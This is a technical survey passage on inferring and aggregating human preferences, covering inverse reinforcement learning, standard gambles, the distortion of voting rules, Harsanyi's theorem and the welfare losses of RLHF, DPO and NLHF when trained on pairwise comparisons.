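Delays are one way to measure how strongly Ruth prefers cooking to cleaning. Her earlier choice between cleaning tonight and cooking two evenings later distinguished household A from household B, and the robot can learn more by varying the wait. With the same discount factor of 0.9, in household A she would wait up to 11 evenings for cooking rather than have cleaning tonight, but in household B she would wait only one. The robot can conclude that cleaning is worth between 28% and 31% as much to her as cooking in household A, and between 81% and 90%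 as much in household B. If the discount factor is unknown, the robot can measure it separately by letting her choose between one cooked dinner tonight and two later on.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to square x. Its behaviour doesn't show whether square y is worth something too. The experimenter could then add walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y, then y must be worth at least 48% as much as x, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing of value elsewhere.

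### Several environments

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. One is that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes what a person does in any environment. No experiment on behaviour can remove this ambiguity. The other is that a particular environment may not force a choice that would tell two reward functions apart, and here more environments help. If the experimenter can create any environment on a fixed set of d states, the number needed to learn all the rewards to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, grows only like log(d/ε). (The result excludes people who are indifferent between all states, since they might behave in any way at all.)

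Amin and Singh acknowledge that such freedom is unrealistic, so they also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many estimates they tried was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) vary the task's reward instead of the environment. For instance, a robot may know the reward for a driver's task, such as parking, but not the reward the driver attaches to general standards, such as courtesy to pedestrians. The driver maximises the sum of the two. In each state, the robot lets the person either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the known and unknown rewards must add up to at least 0. The robot then adjusts the known reward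 and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. Each demonstration covers all the states at once, so if every unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to locate them all to within 0.01. The task rewards supply a unit of measurement, so only an added constant stays unknown.

If the robot can't choose the tasks, it may never learn the rewards, but it can still limit how often it needs correcting. For example, if the same task keeps coming up, the robot needs only one correction, even though it learns nothing new from the repeats. Amin and colleagues describe an algorithm that makes at most on the order of d² × log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards and a mistake is a policy that falls short of the person's best by more than ε.

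Experiments take people's time, so it helps to choose them well. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner picks the environment where it predicts its current estimate will perform worst. In one example, a person walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. Repeating one maze would reveal only the nearest goal, but three well-chosen mazes revealed all the goals and most of the lava.

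All these experimenters choose the environments, but with noisy choices, two environments that happen to differ may be enough. Cao and colleagues found that noisy behaviour in a single environment leaves one number per state undetermined. Two environments with the same S states leave 2S unknown numbers, but both must imply the same reward for every pair of state and action, which gives one equation per pair. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition. It uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a. Each block consists of I − γ₁P¹ₐ and I − γ₂P²ₐ side by side, where P¹ₐ and P²ₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. The choices determine the rewards up to an added constant if and only if this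 matrix has rank 2S − 1. The condition always holds when there is only one state, which is the bandit case from the previous section.

The condition fails whenever some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what anyone does. Observing Ruth in any number of environments then can't reveal her whole reward function, because her enjoyment of sunshine never affects her choices. A robot that can't change the weather can find the best policy without this information, since her enjoyment adds the same amount to every policy. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which partial knowledge of the rewards is enough to find the best policy in a new environment.

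*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for people who choose without error and whose rewards depend on features of what happens. If every path through a house spends as long in the kitchen as in the hall, no feedback in that house can distinguish a liking for the kitchen from a liking for the hall, though feedback in a house with a different floor plan could. The paper also compares kinds of feedback. With a budget of five items, demonstrations narrowed down the rewards most, because each one implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between arbitrary pairs of paths narrowed them down most, because they can reveal the order of all paths, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate.

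### Gambles

The robot can offer gambles instead of packages of chores, which avoids assuming that a second evening of cleaning is as good as the first. Suppose it offers Ruth a choice between cleaning for certain and a lottery in which it cooks with probability p and gardens otherwise. In the compromise household, her utilities are 0.6 for cooking, 0.4 for cleaning and 0 for gardening, so the lottery has an expected utility of 0.6p. She switches from cleaning to the lottery when p rises above 2/3. The robot can find this turning point to within 0.01 in six choices by starting at p = 1/2 and halving the remaining range after each answer.

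This is the *standard gamble*. In general, if someone is indifferent at probability p, then

u(middle) = u(worst) + p × (u(best) − u(worst)).

With M options, the robot needs one such probability for each of the M − 2 options between the best and the worst. Amin and Singh's algorithm first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, then asks the person to choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two.

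In household A, Ruth's turning point is 1/6. In household B, where her utilities are 0.40 for cooking, 0.35 for cleaning and 0.25 for gardening, it is 2/3, the same as in the compromise household. Her utilities in those two households look very different, but on a scale from 0 for gardening to 1 for cooking, cleaning is 2/3 in both. Gambles fix a person's utilities only up to scale and zero point, and unit-sum normalisation needs a meaningful zero. The robot could supply one by adding an option to do nothing. In household B, Ruth would then prefer a lottery between cooking and nothing to gardening only if the chance of cooking was above 62.5%. In the compromise household, where gardening is worth no more to her than nothing, she would prefer the lottery if there was any chance of cooking.

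The method assumes that people choose the gamble with the highest expected utility. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis list this *expected utility hypothesis* as one of the two main assumptions of preference elicitation. If it is false, a robot that varies p may be measuring something other than how strongly people prefer things, such as their fear of ending up with the worst outcome.

Lazzati and Metelli represent a person's attitude to risk as a curve and show how much evidence an observer may need to identify it. If nothing in the environment is random, the curve doesn't affect which policies are best, so the observer can't learn about it from behaviour there. But they prove that, once the curve's two end points are fixed, the observer can identify it uniquely from all the person's deterministic optimal policies for every possible environment and every possible reward function. This requires at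 least three states, two actions and two steps.

They also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step task with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. For example, a person might gamble for €150 if they already had €1,000, but take a safe €50 if they had nothing. A robot that offers Ruth the same lottery on different evenings may therefore get different turning points, depending on how her week has gone.

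### Asking for numbers

The robot could also ask people how much options are worth to them. If their answers are on a common scale, even one number per person helps a robot that can't choose at random. For example, each person could name their favourite option and its value. The robot would then add up the values reported for each option and pick the one with the highest total.

1. Nobody values the best option for the group more than their own favourite. Its welfare is therefore at most V, the sum of all the reported values.
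2. The scores of the M options add up to V, so the highest score is at least V/M.
3. The winner's welfare is at least its score, so the rule loses at most a factor of M.

For ten options, this factor is 10, compared with 51 for plurality. The proof doesn't require anyone's utilities to add up to 1.

The answers can be very rough. With 1,024 options and unit-sum utilities, a person's favourite is worth between 1/1,024 and 1. Powers of two divide that interval into ten ranges, and four bits are enough to identify the right one. Rounding the value down to the bottom of its range at most doubles the worst-case factor, which gives a guarantee of 2,048. Naming the favourite takes another ten bits, for a total of 14. A full ranking takes about 8,770 bits and still leaves every deterministic rule with a worst-case factor of more than 520,000. Choosing an option uniformly at random would guarantee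 a factor of 1,024 with no information, so the four bits help only a robot that may not choose randomly. Mandal and colleagues studied the general trade-off between bits and distortion.

One number is not enough to find a compromise. In the earlier example with 100 people, each valued a different favourite at 0.51 and a shared second choice at 0.49. The rule would pick somebody's favourite, which gives the group about a hundredth of the utility that the shared second choice would.

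A robot that has full rankings can find such options with more questions. It asks for the value v of a person's favourite, then how far down the ranking the options are still worth at least v/2, v/4, v/8 and so on. It can find each cut-off by repeatedly asking for the value of an option halfway along the remaining stretch. With 1,024 options, ten cut-offs take at most ten questions each, or 101 with the first. The robot now knows every utility to within a factor of two, except for those below v/1,024, which it counts as 0. Rounding each known utility down and picking the option with the highest total loses at most a factor of 3:

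1. The best option's true welfare is at most twice its estimated total, plus V/1,024 for the utilities that the robot ignored.
2. The winner's estimated total is at least as high as the best option's. It is also at least V/1,024, by the argument for favourites.
3. The best option's welfare is therefore at most three times the winner's estimated total, which is no higher than the winner's true welfare.

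For comparison, no rule based on rankings alone can guarantee a factor below 16 with that many options, even if it uses chance. In the example with 100 people, the shared option would get an estimated 25.5 and each favourite 0.51. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) showed more generally that, with a limited number of numerical questions, deterministic rules can outperform every rule that has only rankings, including randomised ones. People can also be asked whether one option is at least some number of times better than another.

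A few numbers also help a lot when each person receives a different item. With rankings alone, the worst-case factor for deterministic rules is of order N², where N is the number of people and of items. Ebadian and Shah's *Every Bit Helps* cites a result that two questions per person reduce it to order √N. In other problems, people choose each other and the matching must be stable, meaning that no two people would both rather leave their partners for one another. One question per person is then enough for a factor of 2, according to *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026). Getting much closer to the optimum is far harder.

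People may find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, and they have a reason to exaggerate if the robot adds the numbers up. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) treats the numbers as predictions that could be wrong, whether they come from people or from a machine-learning model. The robot has reliable rankings, and the aim is for it to do well if the predictions are right without risking too much if they are wrong.

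No deterministic rule can be safe against wrong predictions and also guarantee a factor below M − 1 when they are right. Suppose there are M − 1 favourites with equally many supporters, everyone has the same second choice, and the prediction is that each person values their top two options at 1/2 each. If the robot picks the shared second choice, it may achieve nothing, because people may value only their favourites. If it picks a favourite, it loses a factor of M − 1 when the prediction is right. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that the best possible trade-off is a factor of order λM if the predictions are right and M³/λ if they are wrong, where the designer chooses λ between 1 and M. Their rule uses only the predicted values of people's favourites. Being told which option is best for the group, without any values, doesn't improve the order of the guarantee.

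The problem is much easier for a robot that is allowed to choose at random. With probability 1/2 it picks the option the predictions favour, and otherwise it uses the stable-lottery rule. It then loses at most a factor of 2 if the predictions are right and a factor of 4√M if they are wrong.

### Comparing one person with another

All the rules that use numerical utilities add Ruth's to Ines's, so the two sets of utilities still need a common scale. Choices among packages, delays and gambles don't provide one, because doubling all of Ines's utilities wouldn't change those choices either. Known task rewards or payments can provide a unit for each person, but we still wouldn't know whether that unit is worth the same to both.

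Normalising lets us proceed without that knowledge. Besides the reasons already given, such as equal influence, Aziz justifies it with two interpretations of the normalised numbers. They can measure what share of the greatest possible happiness a person gets, which may matter more than the amount. They can also represent how likely a person is to like each option. If exactly one chore will turn out to suit Ruth, the probabilities add up to 1 without any further assumption.

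But the recommended option can depend on the normalisation. Suppose Ruth places no value on gardening and values cooking four times as much as cleaning, while Ines places no value on cooking and likes cleaning and gardening equally.

| | Cook | Clean | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, unit-sum | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Ines, unit-sum | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Sum** | **0.80** | **0.70** | **0.50** |
| Ruth, 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
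| Ines, 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **1.25** | **1** |

The robot should cook under unit-sum normalisation and clean under 0-to-1 scaling. Both fit every gamble that Ruth or Ines might accept, and both have the same zero. They differ only in how much weight they give Ines. Unit-sum normalisation splits one point between the two chores she likes, while 0-to-1 scaling gives each chore a full point.

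The weights also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the robot learns to iron, which Ines likes twice as much as cleaning and Ruth doesn't value at all. On the 0-to-1 scale, cleaning falls to 0.5 for Ines, and cooking now has the higher total, 1 to 0.75, although nobody's feelings about cooking or cleaning have changed. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), economists have derived 0-to-1 scaling followed by summing from several sets of axioms. One of these, by Dhillon and Mertens, avoids the problem by assuming a set of alternatives broad enough to include the best and worst that could happen to each person, which a list of three chores is far too narrow to do.

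Normalising can also hide who is better off. *Jealousy-freeness and other common properties in Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (2020) gives an example with four items and two people. One person values every item at 1, and the other values a single item at 1 and the rest at 0. If the second person gets that item and the first gets the other three, their utilities are 3 and 1. After normalisation, they are 3/4 and 1, so the person who had three times as much now appears to have less. This loses the information that fairness depends on, but only for an observer who thinks the original numbers are comparable.

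### Harsanyi's argument

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

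The last assumption makes the group's value for a prospect depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their utilities for the two, and a group that follows expected utility must also value the toss at the average of its values for the two outcomes. Only a weighted sum of utilities, plus possibly a constant, always has this property. Multiplying utilities fails in the all-or-nothing household, where the product is 0 for both cooking and gardening, but a toss between them gives Ruth and Ines 1/2 each, so the product is 1/4 instead of the average, 0.

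Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this may count in favour of the product. A toss gives both housemates a chance, which seems fairer than cooking for Ruth, yet a group that adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent between the two. Diamond therefore rejected the requirement that a group's preferences follow expected utility.

Amartya Sen questioned whether utilities inferred from gambles measure how much people benefit. Ruth's turning point of 2/3 might mean that cleaning gives her two thirds of the satisfaction of cooking. Or it might give her only 4/9 of that satisfaction, and she dislikes risk, valuing a gamble by the average square root of satisfaction. If Ines is the same with cooking and gardening swapped, their gamble utilities add up to 1.33 for cleaning and 1 for each of the other chores. Under the second interpretation, their satisfactions add up to 0.89 for cleaning and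 1 for each of the others. Cleaning is therefore the best chore on one measure and the worst on the other, and no gamble that either of them accepts would show which measure is right.

Harsanyi's theorem also does not determine the weights. If we double Ines's utilities and halve her weight, the weighted sum stays the same, so equal weights mean nothing until somebody chooses the units of utility. Harsanyi thought that people could choose the units by imagining an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Someone imagining this has to judge whether it is better to be Ruth on an evening when the robot cooks or Ines on an evening when it gardens. Ruth and Ines never face that choice, so the robot cannot learn the answer by watching them.

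## How large is the loss in typical rather than worst cases?

With ten options, plurality can lose a factor of 51 of social welfare, but only if people's utilities are the worst that fit their choices. Most groups will lose less. To estimate how much less, we have to assume something about how often different utilities occur.

### The best rule for random utilities

Boutilier and colleagues studied a model in which each person's utilities come independently from the same probability distribution, which treats all options alike. Utilities need not add up to 1. They proved that the rule with the highest expected welfare gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking and picks the option with the most points. The points for k-th place are the average utility of a k-th choice.

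If Ruth ranks cooking second, the robot's best estimate of what cooking is worth to her is the average utility of a second choice. Nothing else in the rankings can improve that estimate, because the distribution is symmetric across options and other people's tastes are unrelated to hers. An option's expected welfare is the sum of these estimates across people, so the robot should pick the option with the highest sum.

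Suppose every utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One person's M utilities cut that interval into M + 1 pieces, which have the same average length. (M + 1 random points divide a circle into arcs of equal average length, and cutting the circle at one of the points turns it into the interval.) A person's k-th choice therefore has an average utility of (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1). For three chores, the averages are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average falls by the same amount from each place to the next, so the best rule is Borda.

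If utilities are instead unit-sum and spread evenly over the triangle of possible utilities, the three places are worth 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 on average. The gap between first and second place is twice the gap between second and third, so the best rule gives favourites more weight than Borda does.

### What favourites and rankings recover

The achievable gain is how much better the best option for the group is than a random option. If utilities are independent and uniform and the group is large, we can calculate what share of this gain the robot gets from each kind of information.

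1. The robot first estimates each person's utilities. A favourite is worth M/(M + 1) on average. Since the average over all options is 1/2, each of the others is worth M/(2(M + 1)), exactly half as much. A robot that knows only favourites can therefore do no better than plurality.
2. Now take any two options and one person. If the robot knows only the favourite, it sees a gap between the two only when one of them is that favourite, which has probability 2/M. The gap is then M/(2(M + 1)), so the average squared gap is M/(2(M + 1)²). With full rankings, the average squared gap is M/(6(M + 1)). Between the true utilities, it is 1/6.
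3. When we add up many people, the totals approximately follow a normal distribution. The highest of M such totals exceeds their average by an amount proportional to the typical gap between two of them. The same constant applies to the robot's estimates and to true welfare, so it cancels. The robot's share of the gain is the square root of its average squared gap divided by the true one.

The result is √(3M)/(M + 1) for favourites and √(M/(M + 1)) for rankings. The same method works for unit-sum utilities distributed uniformly over the triangle, or over the corresponding simplex for other numbers of options.

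| Options | Favourites, independent utilities | Rankings, independent utilities | Favourites, unit-sum | Rankings, unit-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% | 83% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 71% | 93% |
| 100 | 17% | 99.5% | 43% | 98% |

The rest of the ranking adds little with three options but accounts for most of the gain with a hundred. Using only favourites works better under the unit-sum assumption because a person's first choice then tends to stand out more from the rest. Borda is no longer the best rule under this assumption, but it still recovers 87% of the gain for any number of options.

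Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, compared how effectively plurality and Borda represent voters' preferences. Borda was markedly more effective with three or more options, and with many options hardly any system could improve on it.

The calculation also gives a different answer about how much of each ranking the robot needs. In the worst case, knowing each person's top √M or so of the M options is enough for the best possible guarantee, up to a constant factor. But with 100 options and independent uniform utilities, an ordered list of everyone's top ten recovers only 52% of the achievable gain. If people instead name their top 50 in no particular order, the robot recovers 86%. In simulations of small groups, *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, 2022) also found that approving the better half of the options worked very well when people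 preferred options close to them in space.

### Why the measured losses are so small

Boutilier and colleagues tested Borda on 1,000 simulated groups for each of several group sizes, again with uniform utilities. They measured the actual ratio of the best option's welfare to the Borda winner's, instead of the worst ratio that the rankings allow. For 100 people, the average ratio was 1.0069 with three options, 1.0036 with ten and 1.0027 with twenty. The ratio never exceeded 1.1 in any group.

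These figures fit the calculated shares, which predict about 1.006 for three options and 1.004 for ten. But a random option would do well too. With 100 people and ten options, expected total welfare is about 50 for a random option, 52.2 for plurality, 54.2 for Borda and 54.4 for the best option. Plurality misses half of the possible gain over a random option but loses only 4% of the welfare, because even the best option is only about 9% better than a random one.

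The loss shrinks further as the group grows, because individual tastes average out and every option ends up worth close to 1/2 per person. With a million people, plurality loses about 0.04%. In this model, rankings are therefore much more informative than favourites when there are many options, but the model is a poor guide to how much welfare is at stake.

### Tests on real preferences

Boutilier and colleagues ran a test on real people using Jester, a collection of 4.1 million joke ratings. They took the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 users who had rated all eight, and treated the ratings as utilities. From 100 groups of 100 users, they computed how many points each place in a user's ranking should get to give the highest welfare. They then tested this scoring rule and three standard rules on 406 new groups.

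| Rule | Average ratio of best welfare to winner's welfare |
|---|---|
| Borda | 1.0061 |
| Learned points | 1.0086 |
| Highest harmonic score | 1.0089 |
| Approval of each person's top three | 1.0113 |

The learned rule gave 0.25 points for first place, then 0.15 falling gradually to 0.10 for seventh, and 0 for last, so a user's favourite and least favourite jokes both stood out from the rest. It still did slightly worse than Borda on the new groups, which Boutilier and colleagues attribute to mild overfitting. All the ratios are close to 1 partly because they shifted the ratings from a scale of −10 to 10 to one of 0 to 20. This adds ten points per person to every joke, which shrinks the relative differences between jokes. They call the results "merely suggestive", and they did not test plurality.

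Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, compared plurality with Borda and seven other well-known rules. They ran 10,000 simulations per setting, each with eight voters and ten options. The settings used random unit-sum utilities, Jester ratings or real rankings, including 5,000 people's rankings of sushi and 30 people's rankings of T-shirt designs. When the group had to choose one option, Borda performed well in all of the settings, and plurality did not.

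Plurality did well when the group chose several options and each person benefited only from the chosen option they liked best, because favourites are then closer to the information the robot needs. A household that could serve three dishes would lose less by asking only for favourites than one that had to agree on a single dish.

The tests also compared two rules designed for the worst case. One minimises distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the winner's, and the other minimises the largest possible difference between them. The second rule did better on average in every experiment, even when Caragiannis and colleagues judged both by the ratio. It also beat all the well-known rules except when choosing a single joke. Its average loss was generally below 0.1 per person, while the worst-case bound for a rule that doesn't use chance is 0.5. The rule with the lowest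 distortion is therefore not necessarily the best in practice.

The sushi and T-shirt data contain rankings but no utilities, so the researchers drew random utilities that fit each ranking. These tests show how often real people's rankings conflict, but they cannot show what happens when one side of a conflict cares more than the other. The Jester ratings do come from the users themselves. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, a newer paper, compares standard rules on recommendation data and opinion surveys. It also builds utilities from a model, where a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features.

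One experiment with real participants had the opposite result. Ianovski describes a study in which people voted for options that paid them different amounts of money, so the researchers could measure welfare directly. Plurality produced higher total payoffs than Borda or approval voting. People in such experiments can vote strategically, whereas the simulations above assume honest rankings. In Ianovski's own simulations of strategic voting, rules that put most of their weight on the top places were harder to manipulate.

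### Binomial voting

The best number of points to give each place depends on the distribution of utilities, which a robot may not know. In *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues looked for a rule that works for any distribution between 0 and 1, as long as all utilities are drawn from it independently. They proved that, with two options, the majority's choice always has the highest expected welfare and the highest *expected distortion*. They define expected distortion as the average of the winner's welfare divided by the best option's, so 1 is perfect.

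For more options, they propose *binomial voting*, which gives a person's k-th choice as many points as there are ways to choose k or more of the M options. With three options, the points are 7, 4 and 1. These are equally spaced, so the rule picks the same winner as Borda. With ten options, the points start at 1,023, 1,013 and 968, drop quickly in the middle, and end at 11 and 1.

Each of a person's M utilities independently has an even chance of exceeding the distribution's median, ν. The utility of the k-th choice exceeds ν if at least k of the M utilities do, and the probability of this is the number of points binomial voting gives the k-th choice, divided by 2^M. An option's total points, divided by 2^M, are therefore the expected number of people who value it above the median. This number averages N/2 across the options, where N is the number of people, so it is at least N/2 for the winner,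 whose expected welfare is then at least νN/2. No option can have a welfare above N, so binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the best expected welfare.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a random option also meets it: on average, N/2 people value an option above the median. Binomial voting meets the guarantee without relying on chance. Another result of Gonczarowski and colleagues, that approving the top half guarantees a third of the best expected welfare for every distribution symmetric around 1/2, is also weaker than it sounds. For these distributions, a random option has an expected welfare of N/2, which is at least half of the best.

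In practice the rule should do much better than its guarantee. By the same calculation as before, it recovers 93% of the achievable gain with ten options and uniform utilities, compared with 95% for Borda. Gonczarowski and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed distribution and a large enough group, the rule with the highest expected welfare has almost the highest expected distortion, so it matters little which of the two we maximise.

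### Correlated tastes and polarised groups

Gonczarowski and colleagues regard the independence assumption as the main limitation of their model, because some options really are better than others, and someone whose favourite candidate is a Republican will probably prefer another Republican to a Democrat.

Even when options differ in average value, the best one is also the most common favourite if people's tastes vary around each average independently and by equal amounts. A large group will then find it with either kind of information. Favourites can fail to identify the best option when people disagree more about some options than others. Suppose a large town has ten options, one of which is a compromise that everyone values at 0.6. Each person's utilities for the other nine are random numbers between 0 and 1, so those options are worth 0.5 on average. The compromise is someone's favourite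 only if all nine others fall below 0.6, which happens about 1% of the time. Each of the others is the favourite of about 11% of people. Plurality therefore picks one of them and loses a sixth of the achievable welfare, however large the town is.

Rankings solve this problem. Borda gives an option one point for each option it beats in a person's ranking. The compromise beats each rival 60% of the time, so it averages 5.4 points per person, while each of the others averages 4.4. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) likewise found that Borda performed well and plurality badly in simulations that varied how closely tastes were correlated and how candidates were spread in space.

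Borda can still miss a compromise when the town splits into two camps. Suppose 51% of people have Ruth's utilities from the compromise household (0.6 for cooking, 0.4 for cleaning and 0 for gardening) and 49% have Ines's, which are the same with cooking and gardening swapped. Borda gives cooking 1.02 points per person, cleaning 1 and gardening 0.98. It picks cooking, as plurality does, and the average person gets 0.31 instead of the 0.40 that cleaning would give. Adding people to both camps in the same proportions doesn't reduce this loss, because everyone in a camp has the same tastes and so they don't average out.

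Rankings also don't help when one group cares more than the other, as in household B. If 70% of a town have Ruth's utilities from that household and 30% have Ines's, plurality and Borda both pick cooking, which has an average utility of 0.28, even though cleaning has an average utility of 0.52.

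## Does the same limit affect language models trained on human comparisons?

Developers train a language model first to predict text and then to give the kind of answers people prefer. For the second stage, they most often show someone two responses to the same prompt and record which one that person chooses. The data sets pool choices from many people, who are usually anonymous and may each have made only a few comparisons. One model must answer everyone, although people disagree about what a good answer is. Developers learn more from comparisons than from each person's favourite response, but even unlimited comparisons may not show which response is best for the group.

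### What comparisons add to favourites

The developer chooses which two responses to compare, so people also judge options that nobody would pick first. In the earlier example of 100 people with different favourites and a shared second choice, the shared option would win 99% of comparisons with any favourite, even if everyone chose perfectly.

If choices are noisy, comparisons also reveal something about strength of preference. Suppose half of a town's people have Ruth's utilities from the compromise household and half have Ines's, and each person compares cleaning with cooking once. At β = 5, people choose cleaning 57% of the time. If they instead value their favourite at 0.9 and cleaning at 0.1, cleaning is the worst chore for the town, and they choose it only 32% of the time. If everyone always chose the chore they preferred, the split would be even in both cases.

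But the win rate does not rise in proportion to the strength of the preference. At β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 moves a person's choices 12 percentage points away from an even split, while a gap of 1 moves them only 49 points. Four people with the weak preference therefore cancel out one person with the strong preference, even though that person has more at stake than the four combined.

### Equal comparison rates, unequal welfare

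*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. Suppose a person whose utility for one response exceeds their utility for another by g picks the first with probability F(g). The data reveal the average of F(g) across people, but the difference in welfare depends on the average of g. Each average determines the other if F is a straight line, but if F is curved, two populations can have the same average of F(g) and different averages of g.

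For example, suppose people ask a model for a bread recipe, and it can offer one made with milk or one made with nuts. In the first population, 19.9% of people are allergic to nuts, so they value the milk bread at 1 and the nut bread at 0. Everyone else values the nut bread at 0.1 and the milk bread at 0. In the second population, the allergy is to milk and the preferences are reversed. With β = 5, the results are as follows.

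| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won by milk bread | 50% | 50% |
| Average utility of milk bread | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Average utility of nut bread | 0.080 | 0.199 |

In both populations, each option in a comparison is equally likely to be chosen, so collecting more comparisons does not help tell the populations apart. The proof is like the one about Ruth and Ines's two households, except that here people make mistakes and the developer knows exactly how often.

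### Three ways to train on comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, which scores each response, to people's choices between pairs of responses. The fit assumes that people choose according to the Boltzmann model (called the *Bradley–Terry model* when there are two options), and it treats all the comparisons as if they came from one person. The developer then trains the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a number λ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the probabilities of the responses have shifted.

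*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/λ). As *TODO* (2024) sets out, rearranging this formula gives the reward of a response as λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore adjusts the language model directly until these implied rewards predict people's choices.

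*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) treats training as a game between two models instead of using rewards. Each model produces a response, and people choose between them. The aim is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. Such a model may have to randomise. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, the model gives each response a third of the time.

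With unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards it can assign, RLHF's reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove that, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score. The single reward function may still fit the individual comparisons badly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models that can fit each person's choices may be unable to fit those of the whole population.

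### The best possible guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much welfare these methods can lose. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and need not add up to 1. Each person makes Bradley–Terry choices based on their own utilities, everyone has the same β, and the number of people is unlimited. They prove that the distortion of NLHF is at most

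(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many responses there are. The proof uses the same two slopes as the earlier argument about noisy majorities, β/4 and s = (1 − e^(−β)) / (2(1 + e^(−β))).

1. If a person values response x at u(x) and response y at u(y), the probability of picking x exceeds one half by at most (β/4) × u(x) − s × u(y).
2. This limit is a weighted sum of utilities, so it still holds when we average over people and over the responses that two models give. Utilities then become average welfare.
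3. A model trained by NLHF wins at least half of its comparisons with the best model for the group. So β/4 times its welfare is at least s times the best welfare, which gives a factor of β/(4s), the formula above.

For β = 5, the factor is 2.53. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people 1% of the time choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1, β is about 4.6 and the factor is 2.34.

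With only one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a lower factor. The bread example shows this when extended to 100 recipes, only one of which is free of nuts. The 19.9% with the allergy value that recipe at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values it at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Comparisons split evenly for every pair, so no method can tell from the data which recipe is safe. Any model gives at least one recipe 1% of the time or less, and that could be the safe one. Average utility would then be at most 0.081, a factor of 2.4 below the 0.199 from always giving the safe recipe. The factor approaches 2.53 as the number of recipes grows, the majority's preference weakens and the minority shrinks correspondingly.

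A second comparison from each person would make it possible to identify the safe recipe. If everyone compared it with two others, and their mistakes were independent, it would win both times for 31% of people, compared with 25% for any other recipe. But RLHF and NLHF use only the overall win rates, so they would miss this difference. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower limit still applies to both methods when people each make several comparisons.

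### When the model has to stay near its reference

| Method | Distortion if the model may change freely | Distortion if it must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |

Alipour and Goyal later reduced the bound for Borda from order β² to order β when all pairs are equally common in the data. In the right-hand column, Gölz and colleagues limit the KL divergence and compare each method with the best model within the same limit. They prove that penalizing the divergence has the same effect as a suitable limit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two are equivalent in this setting.

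The exponential loss comes from comparing responses mostly with one that the model cannot give. Suppose β = 5, 97% of people value response a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, and the other 3% value only b. Response c would be best, but the reference model almost never gives it, and the limit keeps training from making it common. That leaves a, with an average utility of 0.194, and b, with 0.03.

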